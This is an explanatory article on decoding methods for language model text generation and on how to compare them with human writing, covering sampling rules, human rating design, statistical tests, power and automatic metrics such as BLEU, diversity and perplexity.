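# Comparing Decoding Methods with Human-Written Text: Human and Automatic Evaluation of Open-Ended Generation across Languages

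## What differs when two decoding methods write from the same model?

Given some text, a language model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A token is a word, part of a word or a single character. A decoding method is the rule that picks the next token from those probabilities. The program adds that token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating until the passage ends. Researchers have proposed many decoding methods, and have tried to evaluate which produces the best text and whether any produces text as good as people's. In *Contrastive Search Is What You Need For Neural Text Generation*, Su and Collier (2022) reported that contrastive search produced text comparable with human writing in 12 of 16 languages.

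Each word a decoding method picks becomes part of the input for the next pick. If two methods differ on even one word, they continue from different texts, so the same model gives different probabilities for the words that follow.

### The rules

Greedy search always picks the most likely next token. Beam search keeps the w most likely partial continuations, extends each by one token, and again keeps the w most likely. This lets it choose a less likely token when that token leads to a more likely sequence. Neither method involves chance, so the same opening always gives the same continuation.

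Sampling draws the next token at random. Pure sampling uses the model's probabilities unchanged. Temperature sampling first raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. A temperature T below 1 favours the likely tokens even more, and a temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more equal.

Most other sampling rules discard some tokens, rescale the rest and draw from those. They differ in where they cut:

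- Top-k sampling, which Fan, Lewis and Dauphin used in *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* (2018), keeps the k likeliest tokens.
- Nucleus sampling, or top-p, comes from Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. It keeps the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.
- Locally typical sampling, from Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Locally Typical Sampling*, starts from a token's surprisal, −log p(v), and from the average surprisal at that position, the entropy H. It ranks tokens by the distance |−log p(v) − H| and keeps the closest ones until their probabilities add up to τ. The reasoning is that speakers avoid words that carry far more or far less information than expected.
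- Min-p sampling, from Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction, usually 0.05 to 0.1, of the likeliest token's probability.

Two further methods share the word "contrastive" and not much else. Su, Lan and colleagues (2022), in *A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation*, introduced contrastive search. It takes the k likeliest tokens, with k usually between 3 and 10, and picks the token v with the highest value of

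(1 − α) × p(v) − α × max s(h(v), h(x))

Here h(v) is the list of numbers the model uses to represent v in its context, h(x) is the same for a token x already in the text, and s is their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical representations. The second term uses the highest similarity between v and any earlier token, so it penalizes v for resembling a token already in the text, and α sets the weight of this penalty. When α = 0, the method is greedy search.

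Contrastive decoding needs two models. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, paired a large "expert" with a small "amateur" and scored each token by

log p(v | expert) − log p(v | amateur)

Small models produce more repetitive and meandering text than large ones, so subtracting the small model's log-probabilities from the large model's should remove some of these faults. But used alone, this score can favor nonsense. In one example from the contrastive decoding paper, the token "NetMessage" scored highest even though the large model gave it a probability of about three in a billion, because the small model's probability was tens of thousands of times lower. The method therefore considers only tokens with at least a fraction α of the large model's top probability, the same kind of cut-off that min-p uses.

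### One next word under each rule

Suppose the text so far is "The boat left at dawn. By noon the crew had sighted a", and the vocabulary has only seven tokens. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Token | Probability | At T = 0.5 | At T = 2 | Highest similarity to an earlier token | Weaker model's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| boat | 35% | 54% | 24% | 0.95 | 50% |
| ship | 25% | 28% | 20% | 0.80 | 24% |
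| whale | 15% | 10% | 16% | 0.45 | 10% |
| storm | 10% | 4% | 13% | 0.50 | 9% |
| reef | 8% | 3% | 12% | 0.55 | 2.5% |
| lighthouse | 5% | 1% | 9% | 0.60 | 4% |
| violin | 2% | 0.2% | 6% | 0.20 | 0.5% |

| Rule and setting | Result |
|---|---|
| Greedy search | picks "boat" |
| Top-k, k = 3 | draws from boat, ship, whale |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | draws from boat, ship, whale, storm, reef |
| Locally typical, τ = 0.2 | draws from whale, ship |
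| Min-p, fraction 0.1 | draws from everything except violin |
| Contrastive search, k = 5, α = 0.6 | picks "whale" |
| Contrastive decoding, α = 0.1 | picks "reef" |

Locally typical sampling drops the most likely word here, "boat", because its surprisal of 1.05 is further from the entropy of 1.66 (in natural logarithms) than that of "whale" (1.90) or "ship" (1.39). At τ = 0.9 it would instead keep the same five tokens as nucleus sampling. Contrastive search rejects "boat" because the text already contains it. Its score is 0.4 × 0.35 − 0.6 × 0.95 = −0.43, compared with −0.21 for "whale". In contrastive decoding, "reef" is chosen because the stronger model gives it 3.2 times the probability that the weaker one does. "Violin" has a higher ratio, 4, but is excluded because its probability of 2% is below the 3.5% cut-off.

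Beam search compares sequences of words, so an example needs a second step. If "boat" has a probability of 35% and the most likely word after it has 30%, the two-word sequence has a probability of 10.5%. If "ship" has a probability of 25% and the most likely word after it has 60%, that sequence has a probability of 15%, and a beam of width 2 ranks it first.

How much the cut matters depends on the shape of the distribution. Nguyen and colleagues print two real cases. After "The battle that ensued", the model gave "was" 70.3% and "lasted" 9.5%, with several other reasonable words behind them. After a sentence explaining that a rainbow comes from the dispersion of something, "light" had 98.3%. A top-k rule with k = 40 would keep 39 more tokens there, nearly all of them useless. At temperature 3 the share of "light" fell to 34.4%, and nucleus sampling let in "water" and "moisture", while min-p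 kept only "light" and "sunlight". (Other researchers dispute whether this makes for better writing.)

### Loops and drift

Decoding methods that look for the most probable text tend to produce repetition. Holtzman and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model, a news opening about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. With beam search, the model named the Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México as the source of the study and then kept repeating the university's name. Holtzman and colleagues counted a text as repetitive if it ended in a phrase that occurred at least three times in a row. By that measure, 73.66% of greedy continuations and 28.94% of beam search continuations (width 16) were repetitive, compared with 0.28% of human texts.

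The repetition arises partly because each time a phrase recurs, the model gives it a higher probability of recurring again. But searching for the likeliest passage is also the wrong goal. Holtzman and colleagues found that human writing has a much lower probability per token than beam-search text, so a better search would move further away from what people write. Meister and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin. If heads comes up 60% of the time, the single likeliest sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but it would almost never occur.

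Loose sampling has the opposite problem and can produce incoherent text. From the same unicorn opening, pure sampling produced "Bolivian Cavalleros" and a professor telling Sky News about lunch. Holtzman and colleagues attribute this to the tail of the distribution, tens of thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely but together are drawn quite often. If the tail holds 5% of the probability at each step, a 200-token passage will contain about ten tokens from it, each of which affects the text that follows.

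Cutting off the tail of low-probability tokens helps, and there is some theory for why. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, proved that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every token drawn has a nonzero probability in the true distribution of language. This guarantee applies only to single tokens, so a passage can still drift off topic. When Su and Collier had GPT-2 Large continue "Kobe Bryant is" with nucleus sampling at p = 0.95, the second sentence was already about Steph Curry, and the text soon moved on to the Dallas Cowboys of the 1950s. Beam search, given the same three words, repeated one sentence about Bryant five times. *Decoding Methods for Neural Narrative Generation* (2020) describes the same tendency to drift in stories written with nucleus sampling, which were vivid and fun to read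 but covered too many topics or changed topic suddenly.

The examples above come from GPT-2, and not all of what they show applies to current models. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured the effective number of plausible next tokens in Llama 2 and Llama 3 models and found that training a model to follow instructions cut that number by a factor of two to five. This leaves a decoding rule fewer plausible tokens to choose from, so two rules that produce different text on GPT-2 may well differ less on a chat model.

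Loops, however, have come back in models that write out long chains of reasoning. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested open models on competition mathematics and counted a response as looping if the same 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times. At low temperature, a 1.5-billion-parameter model looped in 76% of its responses, and a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family looped in 37%. Higher temperatures removed most of the loops but left the smaller models' answers longer than necessary, so Pipis and colleagues call temperature a stopgap.

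### An experiment without a right answer

In translation, the source sentence determines most of the output's content, while open-ended generation leaves far more room. Wiher, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators*, note that beam search does remarkably well at translation but produces incoherent, repetitive stories, and they warn against choosing a decoding method for one task based on results from another. Meister and colleagues suggest that beam search works for translation because translation models usually concentrate their probability on a few words, so the most likely word is also a typical one.

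The same freedom changes how one can score the output. A translation that shares few words with a good human translation is probably a bad one. In open-ended generation, the crew in the example could sight a whale or a storm, and neither would be worse just because the original author chose a reef. The human continuation is one of many good ones, so evaluators can compare the output with it but shouldn't count every difference as an error.

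In the standard experiment, researchers take documents that people wrote and keep the opening of each one as a prefix. A model continues the prefix once under each decoding method, and the rest of the original document serves as the human continuation. Raters judge the texts, and automatic metrics score them. In Su and Collier's English test, GPT-2 Large continued web documents from prefixes of at most 40 tokens, up to a length of 200 tokens. They ran metrics on six decoding methods, and five raters compared continuations in pairs for 200 of the prefixes. Li and colleagues used the first 32 words of news stories, Wikipedia articles and fiction as prefixes, and generated 256 tokens.

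In *Decoding Decoded*, Garces Arias, Li and colleagues (2024) compared decoding methods using seven models, 60 settings and 2.2 million continuations. One of their metrics, the diversity score, falls when a text repeats itself. Human text scored 93.28 out of 100. Nucleus sampling scored 87.60 at p = 0.95 and 46.66 at p = 0.6. Temperature sampling scored 10.56 at T = 0.1, close to beam search, and 93.27 at T = 1. Two settings of one method can therefore differ more than two methods do, so any claim that one method beats another depends on the settings chosen for each.

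### Good, human-looking or varied?

"Comparable with human writing" can mean at least three things: the text is as good as what a person would write, it looks as if a person wrote it, or a set of machine texts varies as much as a set of human texts does. Papers often switch between these meanings without saying so, and a decoding method can do well on one and badly on another.

Two decoding methods used with the same model differ most clearly in how they trade variety for quality. Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019) point out in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* that a model could satisfy any rater by copying sentences from its training data. They built a score from how often a classifier fails to tell machine sentences from human ones. The classifier measures quality when given only the raters' judgements, and adding the model's own probabilities lets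 it detect missing variety too. When they lowered the temperature from 1.0 to 0.7 on a task of writing headlines for news stories, quality rose from 0.58 to 0.92, but variety fell from 0.95 to 0.34, which the raters' judgements alone would not have shown.

How human a text looks to a classifier is a separate matter from how good it is. Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *The Truncation Blind Spot*, ran human texts through five open models and checked which of the writers' words each decoding rule could have produced. Top-k sampling with k = 10 rules out about 18% of the tokens that people chose, and nucleus sampling at p = 0.9 rules out about 8%. In a separate test on GPT-2 models, top-k excluded nouns, verbs and other content words about three and a half times as often as function words. These exclusions leave a statistical trace that a simple classifier can usually detect.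 Some settings of contrastive search brought the classifier close to guessing, but raters gave the method as a whole 2.30 out of 5, against 3.26 for human text. Across 300 rated texts, quality had almost no correlation with the classifier's scores for how machine-like they were.

*Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) measures variety directly. It turns texts into embeddings, lists of numbers whose distances reflect similarity of meaning, and counts how many machine texts fall near some human text and how many human texts have a machine text near them. One task was to think of unusual uses for everyday objects. At temperature 0.3, 97% of the answers from five open models fell near a human answer, but only 21% of the human answers had a model answer near them. At temperature 1.0 the figures were 92% and 50%. A second group of people, equal in size, scored 90%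 and 89%. The models' answers fell near a human answer more often than the second group's did, but even at temperature 1.0 they covered little more than half as many of the human answers. A rater who sees one continuation per prefix cannot notice this gap.

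## How should human raters compare two texts?

In a pairwise comparison, a rater reads a prefix and two continuations of it, then picks the better one or calls a tie. This measures quality but not variety.

### Setting up the comparison

Researchers should draw the prefixes at random from a collection of human texts. If they pick prefixes by hand, they may favour ones that suit their own method, even unintentionally. Both methods then continue every prefix, so an unusually easy one helps both. For a sampling method, the comparison should use the first output, not the best of several. The result applies only to the kind of text in the collection, so a method that wins on encyclopedia articles might lose on stories. *TuringAdvice* (2020), a test in which models and people answer requests for advice, uses 200 Reddit posts from the previous two weeks, so the model cannot have seen the human replies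 in training.

Length matters because a longer text has more room both to say something interesting and to go wrong. In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) cut human and machine stories to at most 150 words, ending each on a full sentence. Both kinds then averaged between 134 and 138 tokens. The drawback is that raters never see whether a story would have reached a good ending.

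Raters shouldn't know which method produced a text, or whether a person wrote it, since they may mark down whatever they believe a machine wrote. Even without a label, stray formatting can reveal the source. Karpinska and colleagues cleaned up formatting artifacts in their human stories. For *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (2025), Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues told raters to disregard special characters and unfinished last sentences. Even with these steps, repetition can still reveal that a machine wrote a text, for example when the same sentence appears five times.

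The order of the two texts should be random for each pair, because some raters favour whichever text they read first. Suppose raters really prefer method A in 60% of pairs, but one verdict in five goes to the left-hand text regardless of content. If A always appears on the left, it wins 68% of verdicts. With random order it wins 58%, which is a much smaller error and doesn't overstate the preference for A.

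Allowing ties spares raters from guessing when they see no difference. Guesses split evenly on average, so they pull the win share towards 50% and add noise. But a tie button also lets bored raters avoid hard decisions. *RankGen* (2022), which presents a method for choosing among candidate continuations, simply instructed freelancers to choose the fragment that better continued the context.

Raters can be asked a single question about overall quality, but many researchers instead ask separately about coherence (whether the text holds together and follows from the prefix), fluency (whether the language is grammatical and natural) and informativeness (whether it says anything worth reading). Separate questions can show differences that an overall rating hides. Three English teachers who rated stories for Karpinska and colleagues gave GPT-2 4.56 out of 5 for grammar and human writers 4.50, but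 for relevance to the prompt they gave GPT-2 2.54 and human writers 3.82.

But raters don't always keep the criteria apart. In *Assessing Quality of Experience in Natural Language Generation of German Text* (Pham, Manakhimova and colleagues, 2026), German speakers rated machine-written summaries on scales between opposite adjectives. Scores for coherent, logical, precise and complete correlated so closely that a factor analysis grouped them into one dimension, which accounted for 54% of the variation. Simplicity formed a separate dimension. If the same holds for continuations, separate questions about coherence and informativeness may get the same answer. A sensible compromise is to choose one overall question in advance as the main measure and use the separate questions to explain its result. Each extra question also adds a chance of a false positive, so the analysis needs a statistical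 correction.

### Choosing between texts or scoring them

The main alternative to pairwise comparison is a Likert scale, on which raters score each text, usually from 1 to 5. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) covers 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 that used human raters to evaluate longer texts. Pairwise comparisons and Likert scales each appeared in 22% of them.

Rating scales need fewer judgements than pairwise comparisons when there are many methods. With six sources of text, each prefix requires six scores or 15 pairwise judgements. Scores also partly show the size of a difference, while a 60% win share could come from a large difference on some prefixes or a barely noticeable one on most of them. The weakness of scales is that each rater decides individually what a 3 means, and that decision depends on what else the rater has been reading.

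Karpinska and colleagues showed how much this matters. They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, to rate stories that humans and a GPT-2 model wrote from the same 200 prompts. Three workers rated each story on four criteria. Some workers saw only one kind of story, and others saw a human story and a GPT-2 story together. The teachers rated the two kinds separately. Each cell below gives the mean score for human stories, then for GPT-2 stories. The ranges in the top row cover three separate days on which workers rated the human stories.

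| Raters and display | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, one kind at a time | 3.86–4.00 / 3.94 | 3.92–4.11 / 3.82 | 3.46–3.71 / 3.44 | 3.37–3.73 / 3.42 |
| Workers, side by side | 3.83 / 3.82 | 3.83 / 3.39 | 3.49 / 2.70 | 3.48 / 2.99 |
| Teachers, one kind at a time | 4.50 / 4.56 | 4.38 / 3.73 | 3.82 / 2.54 | 3.69 / 2.96 |

Workers who saw one kind of story at a time gave GPT-2's stories about the same scores as human-written ones. When the workers saw both kinds side by side, with the same instructions, they rated GPT-2's stories clearly lower on everything except grammar. A researcher who used only the separate design could have concluded that GPT-2, a 2019 model, wrote stories as well as people do.

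The workers who saw texts side by side still gave scores and didn't have to choose a winner. Much of the benefit of a pairwise comparison therefore seems to come from seeing both texts, and a researcher who prefers scales can get that benefit by showing raters all the texts for one prefix together. Meister and colleagues did this in their study of locally typical sampling. Their raters read definitions and examples for each criterion, then scored the stories from all the decoding methods and the human story in random order.

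### Crowd workers and trained raters

The teachers told the two kinds of story apart without seeing them together, so they seem to be the better raters. They read all the human stories first and the GPT-2 stories a week later, so a change in their standards could explain part of the gap. But Karpinska and colleagues repeated the exercise in the same order with three certified teachers from the freelance site Upwork, who also rated the human stories higher on coherence, relevance and likability.

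Many of the crowd workers hardly read the stories. In Mechanical Turk's data, one worker spent an average of 360 seconds per story, but Karpinska and colleagues measured the time between submissions and got an average of 22 seconds and a median of 13. On average, about 42% of the ratings came from workers whose median time was under 40 seconds, even though the workers had good approval records. Requiring an even better record made no notable difference. Using crowd workers also saved little money. Rating 200 stories cost $144 with crowd workers, $187.50 with the teachers and $262.50 with the Upwork teachers.

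Screening and feedback can improve crowd work. *TuringAdvice* used a qualification exam and gave workers feedback. Pham and colleagues excluded workers who finished in less than 40% of the expected time or gave identical answers throughout, and they repeated some questions to catch inconsistent raters. Mei and colleagues found this kind of data filtering in only 6% of papers.

Trained raters disagree as well. Karpinska and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The teachers' alpha was 0.54 for the relevance of GPT-2's stories, but only 0.17 for their coherence and 0.14 for the coherence of human stories. Alpha can be low even when raters are careful. If nearly every story deserves a 4 or a 5 for grammar, small differences between raters can outweigh the real differences between stories. All three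 teachers gave the same grammar score to 35.5% of the human stories, yet alpha was only 0.19.

Two of the teachers later met to discuss the 60 stories on which they had disagreed most. For about 20% of these stories, one of them no longer agreed with their own earlier score. Discussion settled 80% of the remaining disagreements, and the rest came from differences in strictness. The teachers also said they had needed 10 to 20 stories to get used to the scale, while most crowd workers rated only one or two. A practice round would therefore help.

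### Analysing 200 verdicts

Suppose raters compare methods A and B on 200 prefixes, with one verdict per prefix. They prefer A 92 times and B 68 times, and they call 40 ties. (These numbers are invented.) The usual analysis is a sign test:

1. Set the ties aside. That leaves 160 verdicts, of which A won 92, or 57.5%.
2. Assume that raters have no real preference, so that each untied verdict is like a coin toss. A would then win 80 on average, with a standard deviation of √160 / 2 = 6.3.
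3. Work out how often 160 tosses would give a split at least as uneven as 92 to 68, in either direction. The answer is about 7% of the time, so p = 0.07.
4. Calculate a 95% confidence interval for the win share: 57.5% ± 1.96 × √(0.575 × 0.425 / 160), or about 49.8% to 65.2%.

The result is not significant at the usual 5% threshold, but a single changed verdict would have made it significant, since 93 to 67 gives p = 0.048. The interval is more useful than either p-value because it shows the range of preferences consistent with the data, from no preference to A winning nearly two thirds of the time.

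A non-significant result does not show that the two methods are equally good. In *Reference-Based Analysis of Coherence and Diversity in Open-Ended Text Generation*, Garcés Arias (2026) says of an interval that contains zero difference, "it is not evidence of equivalence." To show that two methods are close enough, researchers need an equivalence test with a margin they fix beforehand.

Dropping the ties shrinks the sample from 200 to 160 and hides how often raters saw no difference. With 840 ties instead of 40, the win share and the p-value would have been the same, though raters would have found the texts equally good in 84% of pairs. Papers should therefore report wins, losses and ties, here 46%, 34% and 20%. Counting each tie as half a win for each side keeps the whole sample and gives A a win share of 56%, with an interval from 49.9% to 62.1%.

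### How many verdicts are enough?

Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a difference that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. Suppose that raters truly prefer A in 55% of untied verdicts. The number of verdicts needed is approximately

n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05)² ≈ 780

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The 0.05 in the denominator is the distance between 55% and an even split. Because the formula squares that distance, the number of verdicts needed rises quickly as the difference shrinks. Detecting a 70:30 preference takes about 47 untied verdicts, and detecting 60:40 takes about 194. If a fifth of verdicts are ties, detecting 55:45 takes about 980 pairs in total.

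With the 160 untied verdicts in the example, the chance of detecting a 55:45 preference is only about 24%. Significant results from small samples also exaggerate the preference. The narrowest significant win with 160 verdicts is 93 to 67, or 58%, so if the true share is 55%, the win is significant only when chance has raised the observed share to at least 58%.

Samples of this size are normal. Mei and colleagues found a median of 170 rated samples per paper, and none of the 284 papers had used a power calculation to choose its sample size. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) had already given evidence that underpowered experiments were widespread in language research. For the related task of summarization, *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) estimated power from a large set of human judgements. When two systems differed by one or two points on a common word-overlap score,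 power was about 0.20 with 100 texts and about 0.50 with 500.

### Five raters on one prefix

Having five raters judge each of 200 prefixes gives 1,000 verdicts, more than the 780 needed, but the five verdicts on each prefix are not independent. If A happens to write a good continuation of one prefix and B a dull one, all five raters will probably prefer A, and their agreement is little evidence of how the methods would do on other prefixes. A sign test on all 1,000 verdicts treats them as independent, so it makes the result look more certain than it is.

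The design effect measures how much more uncertain the result really is:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of verdicts per prefix, and ρ is the correlation between two verdicts on the same prefix. Dividing the number of verdicts by the design effect gives the number of independent verdicts that would be equally informative. With five raters per prefix and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 2.2, so 1,000 verdicts are as informative as about 455 independent ones. If raters always agreed, ρ would be 1 and the 1,000 verdicts would be as informative as 200, one for each prefix.

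More raters can't make up for too few prefixes. With ρ = 0.3, even an unlimited number of raters would make 200 prefixes worth no more than 200 / 0.3 = 667 independent verdicts, still short of 780. A fixed budget is better spent on more prefixes than on more raters per prefix, except for a subset that several raters judge so that researchers can measure agreement.

Verdicts from the same rater are correlated too. If five people each judge all 200 pairs and one of them likes A's style, that preference can affect all 200 of that person's verdicts. Even a correlation of 0.02 within each rater's verdicts gives a design effect of 1 + 199 × 0.02, or about 5, ignoring the effect of prefixes. The results then reflect the preferences of those five people more than those of readers in general.

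A simple remedy is to reduce the verdicts for each prefix to one result before testing. *TuringAdvice* takes a majority vote of three workers, but this counts a 2–1 split the same as 3–0. Averaging the verdicts preserves this difference. Another option is the cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole prefixes at random with replacement, keeps all the verdicts for each one, and recalculates the result. The spread of the recalculated results gives a confidence interval. Garcés Arias used 3,000 such draws to analyse the LMU ratings, and notes that the intervals leave out the uncertainty from choosing different raters.

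### Ranking several methods

With more than two methods, researchers can combine all the pairwise verdicts in a Bradley–Terry model. It gives each method i a strength s, and the probability that method i beats method j is

P(i beats j) = s(i) / (s(i) + s(j))

A program finds the strengths that make the observed wins and losses most probable. Only the ratios between strengths matter. If A, B and C have strengths of 9, 6 and 4, A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and A beats C 69% of the time. The model can therefore estimate how A would do against C even if no rater compared them directly, as long as other comparisons connect the two. The basic version doesn't allow ties, but extended versions add a parameter for them.

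The model assumes that a single strength describes each method. If raters prefer A to B for its coherence, B to C for its vocabulary and C to A for its plot, no set of strengths can reproduce all three preferences, but the model will still produce a ranking. Garces Arias and colleagues at LMU had a related problem when they combined several automatic metrics. An extended Bradley–Terry model put every decoding method in a strict order, so they added a technique that can leave two methods unranked relative to each other when each is better in some respect. Confidence intervals for the strengths must also account for clustering because each prefix contributes to many pairs.

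### The LMU Munich ratings

In the LMU study, Garces Arias and colleagues took 50 prompts, half from Wikipedia articles and half from Wikinews, and had Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, continue each one under five decoding methods. With the human continuation, that made six texts per prompt and 300 in total. Two raters gave every text an overall score from 1 to 5. Both had co-written the paper, but they didn't know the source of each text.

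| Source of the text | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Mean | Recorded length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.08 | 3.44 | 3.26 | 129–898 |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 2.70 | 2.68 | 2.69 | 11–266 |
| Top-k sampling, k = 50 | 2.46 | 2.62 | 2.54 | 48–408 |
| Temperature sampling, T = 0.9 | 2.24 | 2.60 | 2.42 | 20–631 |
| Contrastive search, k = 10, α = 0.6 | 2.18 | 2.42 | 2.30 | 22–483 |
| Beam search, width 5 | 1.64 | 2.36 | 2.00 | 115–270 |

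*The Truncation Blind Spot* used the same ratings, so the two papers' scores for contrastive search and human text are not independent evidence.

The two raters' agreement on individual texts was only fair, with a weighted kappa of 0.324. Weighted kappa compares the average difference between their scores with the difference expected by chance, given the scores each rater tended to use. Their scores differed by 0.82 points on average, about a third less than the chance difference of about 1.22 points implied by the kappa. They were within one point of each other on 82.7% of texts, but on a five-point scale many scores would be that close by chance alone.

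Even so, both raters put the six sources in the same order. Averaging over 50 texts removes much of the noise in individual scores. The raters agreed less on the size of the differences. Rater 1 scored the best decoding method more than a point above the worst, while Rater 2 scored it only a third of a point above.

The instructions defined quality as how human-like, fluent and coherent a text seemed. This mixes whether a text is good with whether it looks human, which could favour the human continuations. Length is a bigger concern. The paper states that all texts had a constant length of 256 tokens, but Garcés Arias's 2026 analysis of the same texts reports lengths from 11 to 898. All six texts had at least 128 tokens for only 23 of the 50 prompts. Length can't explain the whole ranking, since nucleus sampling produced the shortest text of all and still did best among the decoding methods.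 But no human text had fewer than 129 tokens, so some of the human lead may come from machine texts that stopped early.

Garces Arias and colleagues also ran a dominance test, which compares sources without choosing a weight for each score. Every text has three scores, one from each of two raters and one from Q*Text, an automatic formula that combines measures of repetition and predictability. Averaging them would require arbitrary weights and would treat a step from 1 to 2 on the rating scale as equal to a step from 4 to 5, which it may not be. In the dominance test, one source dominates another only if its expected quality is at least as high under every way of combining the scores that respects their order. The combination must also respect the sizes of differences in Q*Text, because those are numerically meaningful. If one source has better ratings and another has better Q*Text scores,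 usually neither dominates.

The null hypothesis was that at least one of the five decoding methods strictly dominated human text. To reject it, human text had to pass a separate test against each method at the 5% level, and it passed all five. Garces Arias and colleagues concluded that none of the methods made human writing redundant. This conclusion is modest because a source can avoid being dominated by doing well on just one of the three scores, and the researchers say the result doesn't make human text superior. The average scores suggest a stronger result than the test establishes, since human text came first with both raters and on Q*Text.

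The test result is also fragile. The test assumes that the prompts are independent draws from one population, which is doubtful because they come from two collections and raters may change their standards as they go. The researchers calculated that the conclusion would hold if one of the 50 prompts broke this assumption, but not if two did.

### Can anyone repeat the evaluation?

Repeating a human evaluation is the best way to check its reliability. When Karpinska and colleagues gave the same human-written stories to new crowd workers on three days, with identical instructions and entry requirements, relevance scores averaged 3.71 on the first two days and 3.46 on the third. Agreement on coherence was 0.14, −0.03 and 0.13, so workers on the second day agreed slightly less than expected by chance. On some criteria, GPT-2 appeared to match human writers when compared with one day's scores but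 not with another's.

Most evaluations would be hard to repeat because the papers leave out too much. Mei and colleagues checked for 20 details, such as the number of raters, their instructions and their pay, and found that the median paper mentioned seven, even when any mention counted. About half described the instructions to raters, 46% reported agreement, and 23% didn't give the number of raters. *Natural Language Generation* (2025), an overview of the field, attributes failures to reproduce human evaluations partly to incomplete reporting, but adds that text quality may have no objective value to measure.

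Statistical testing is getting rarer. Garces Arias and colleagues surveyed papers on text generation and found that the share using statistical inference fell from 32.6% in 2022 to 28.0% in 2024, while the share with no statistical validation rose from 57.3% to 61.5%. Only 9% of the papers in Mei and colleagues' sample reported statistical measures for their human evaluation. Researchers are also using human raters less often. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, found human evaluation in 51% of papers from 2020 and 43% of papers from 2025. Of the 2025 papers, 46% used a judge model.

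Publishing the texts and the individual ratings costs little and lets others check the work even if they can't afford new raters. Garces Arias and colleagues published theirs, and a later analysis of that data revealed the uneven text lengths.

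## What do repetition counts and model likelihood measure?

Human ratings take time and money, so researchers also use scores that a program can calculate. Some of these scores compare or count word sequences, and others use a language model to measure how predictable a text is. Either type of score can be high for bad text, but the kinds of bad text differ.

### Overlap with one human text

BLEU, a score developed for machine translation, is based on the share of a machine text's n-grams (runs of n consecutive tokens) that also appear in a human reference text. It takes the geometric mean of the shares for n = 1 to 4 and lowers the result for texts that are too short. ROUGE, developed for summarization, usually measures the share of the reference's n-grams that appear in the machine text.

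Suppose a person continued "By noon the crew had sighted a" like this:

> reef, so the captain slowed down and sent a man up the mast to look for a gap.

Two models continue it differently:

> whale, and everybody ran to the rail to watch it dive.

> reef, so the captain slowed down and sent a gap up the mast to look for a man.

The whale continuation is good, but it shares only "and", "to" and "the" with the human text. The two texts share no two-word sequence, so the continuation's BLEU score is zero. The other machine continuation is nonsense, yet it contains all 18 words of the human text and 16 of its 17 two-word sequences. More human references would help a little, but they could never cover every good continuation.

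Self-BLEU applies the BLEU calculation without any human text, comparing each machine text with the others from the same model. A high score means that the model's texts are similar. A low score means only that they differ, and random strings would also score low.

### Repetition within a text

The diversity score measures repetition inside a single text. It multiplies three shares: the distinct 2-grams as a share of all 2-grams, and the same for 3-grams and 4-grams. Take the sentence "The sea was calm and the sea was calm", counting each word as one token:

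| n | All n-grams | Distinct n-grams | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 5 | 62.5% |
| 3 | 7 | 5 | 71.4% |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 83.3% |

The diversity score is 0.625 × 0.714 × 0.833, or 37%. Adding another "and the sea was calm" to the sentence raises the total number of n-grams but leaves five distinct ones for each n, so the score drops to 7%.

Length affects repetition counts in ordinary writing too, because phrases such as "of the" recur more often as a text gets longer. A one-word continuation has no n-grams to repeat and gets a perfect score under Garcés Arias's definition. A method that tends to stop early therefore has an advantage unless researchers compare texts of equal length.

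Random words also get a very high diversity score. If a program draws 200 tokens with equal probability from a vocabulary of 50,000, the chance that even one 2-gram repeats is below one in 100,000, so the score is almost certainly 100%. Shuffling the sentences of a good story would barely change its score.

### Likelihood under a language model

Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. For a text of N tokens it is

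perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens))

A perplexity of 20 means that the model gave the tokens a geometric mean probability of 1 in 20. Researchers have long used perplexity to test models on human text, where a lower value means that the model predicts it better. To evaluate decoding methods, they instead use a fixed model to score machine-generated text. A low value then shows only that the text is predictable to the scoring model.

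The coherence score measures nearly the same thing as perplexity. It is the average log-probability that another language model gives to the tokens of a continuation, given the prefix. If the same model scores the same tokens, perplexity is exp(−coherence), so a coherence score of −1.56 corresponds to a perplexity of 4.8. Despite its name, the coherence score does not measure whether a story's events fit together.

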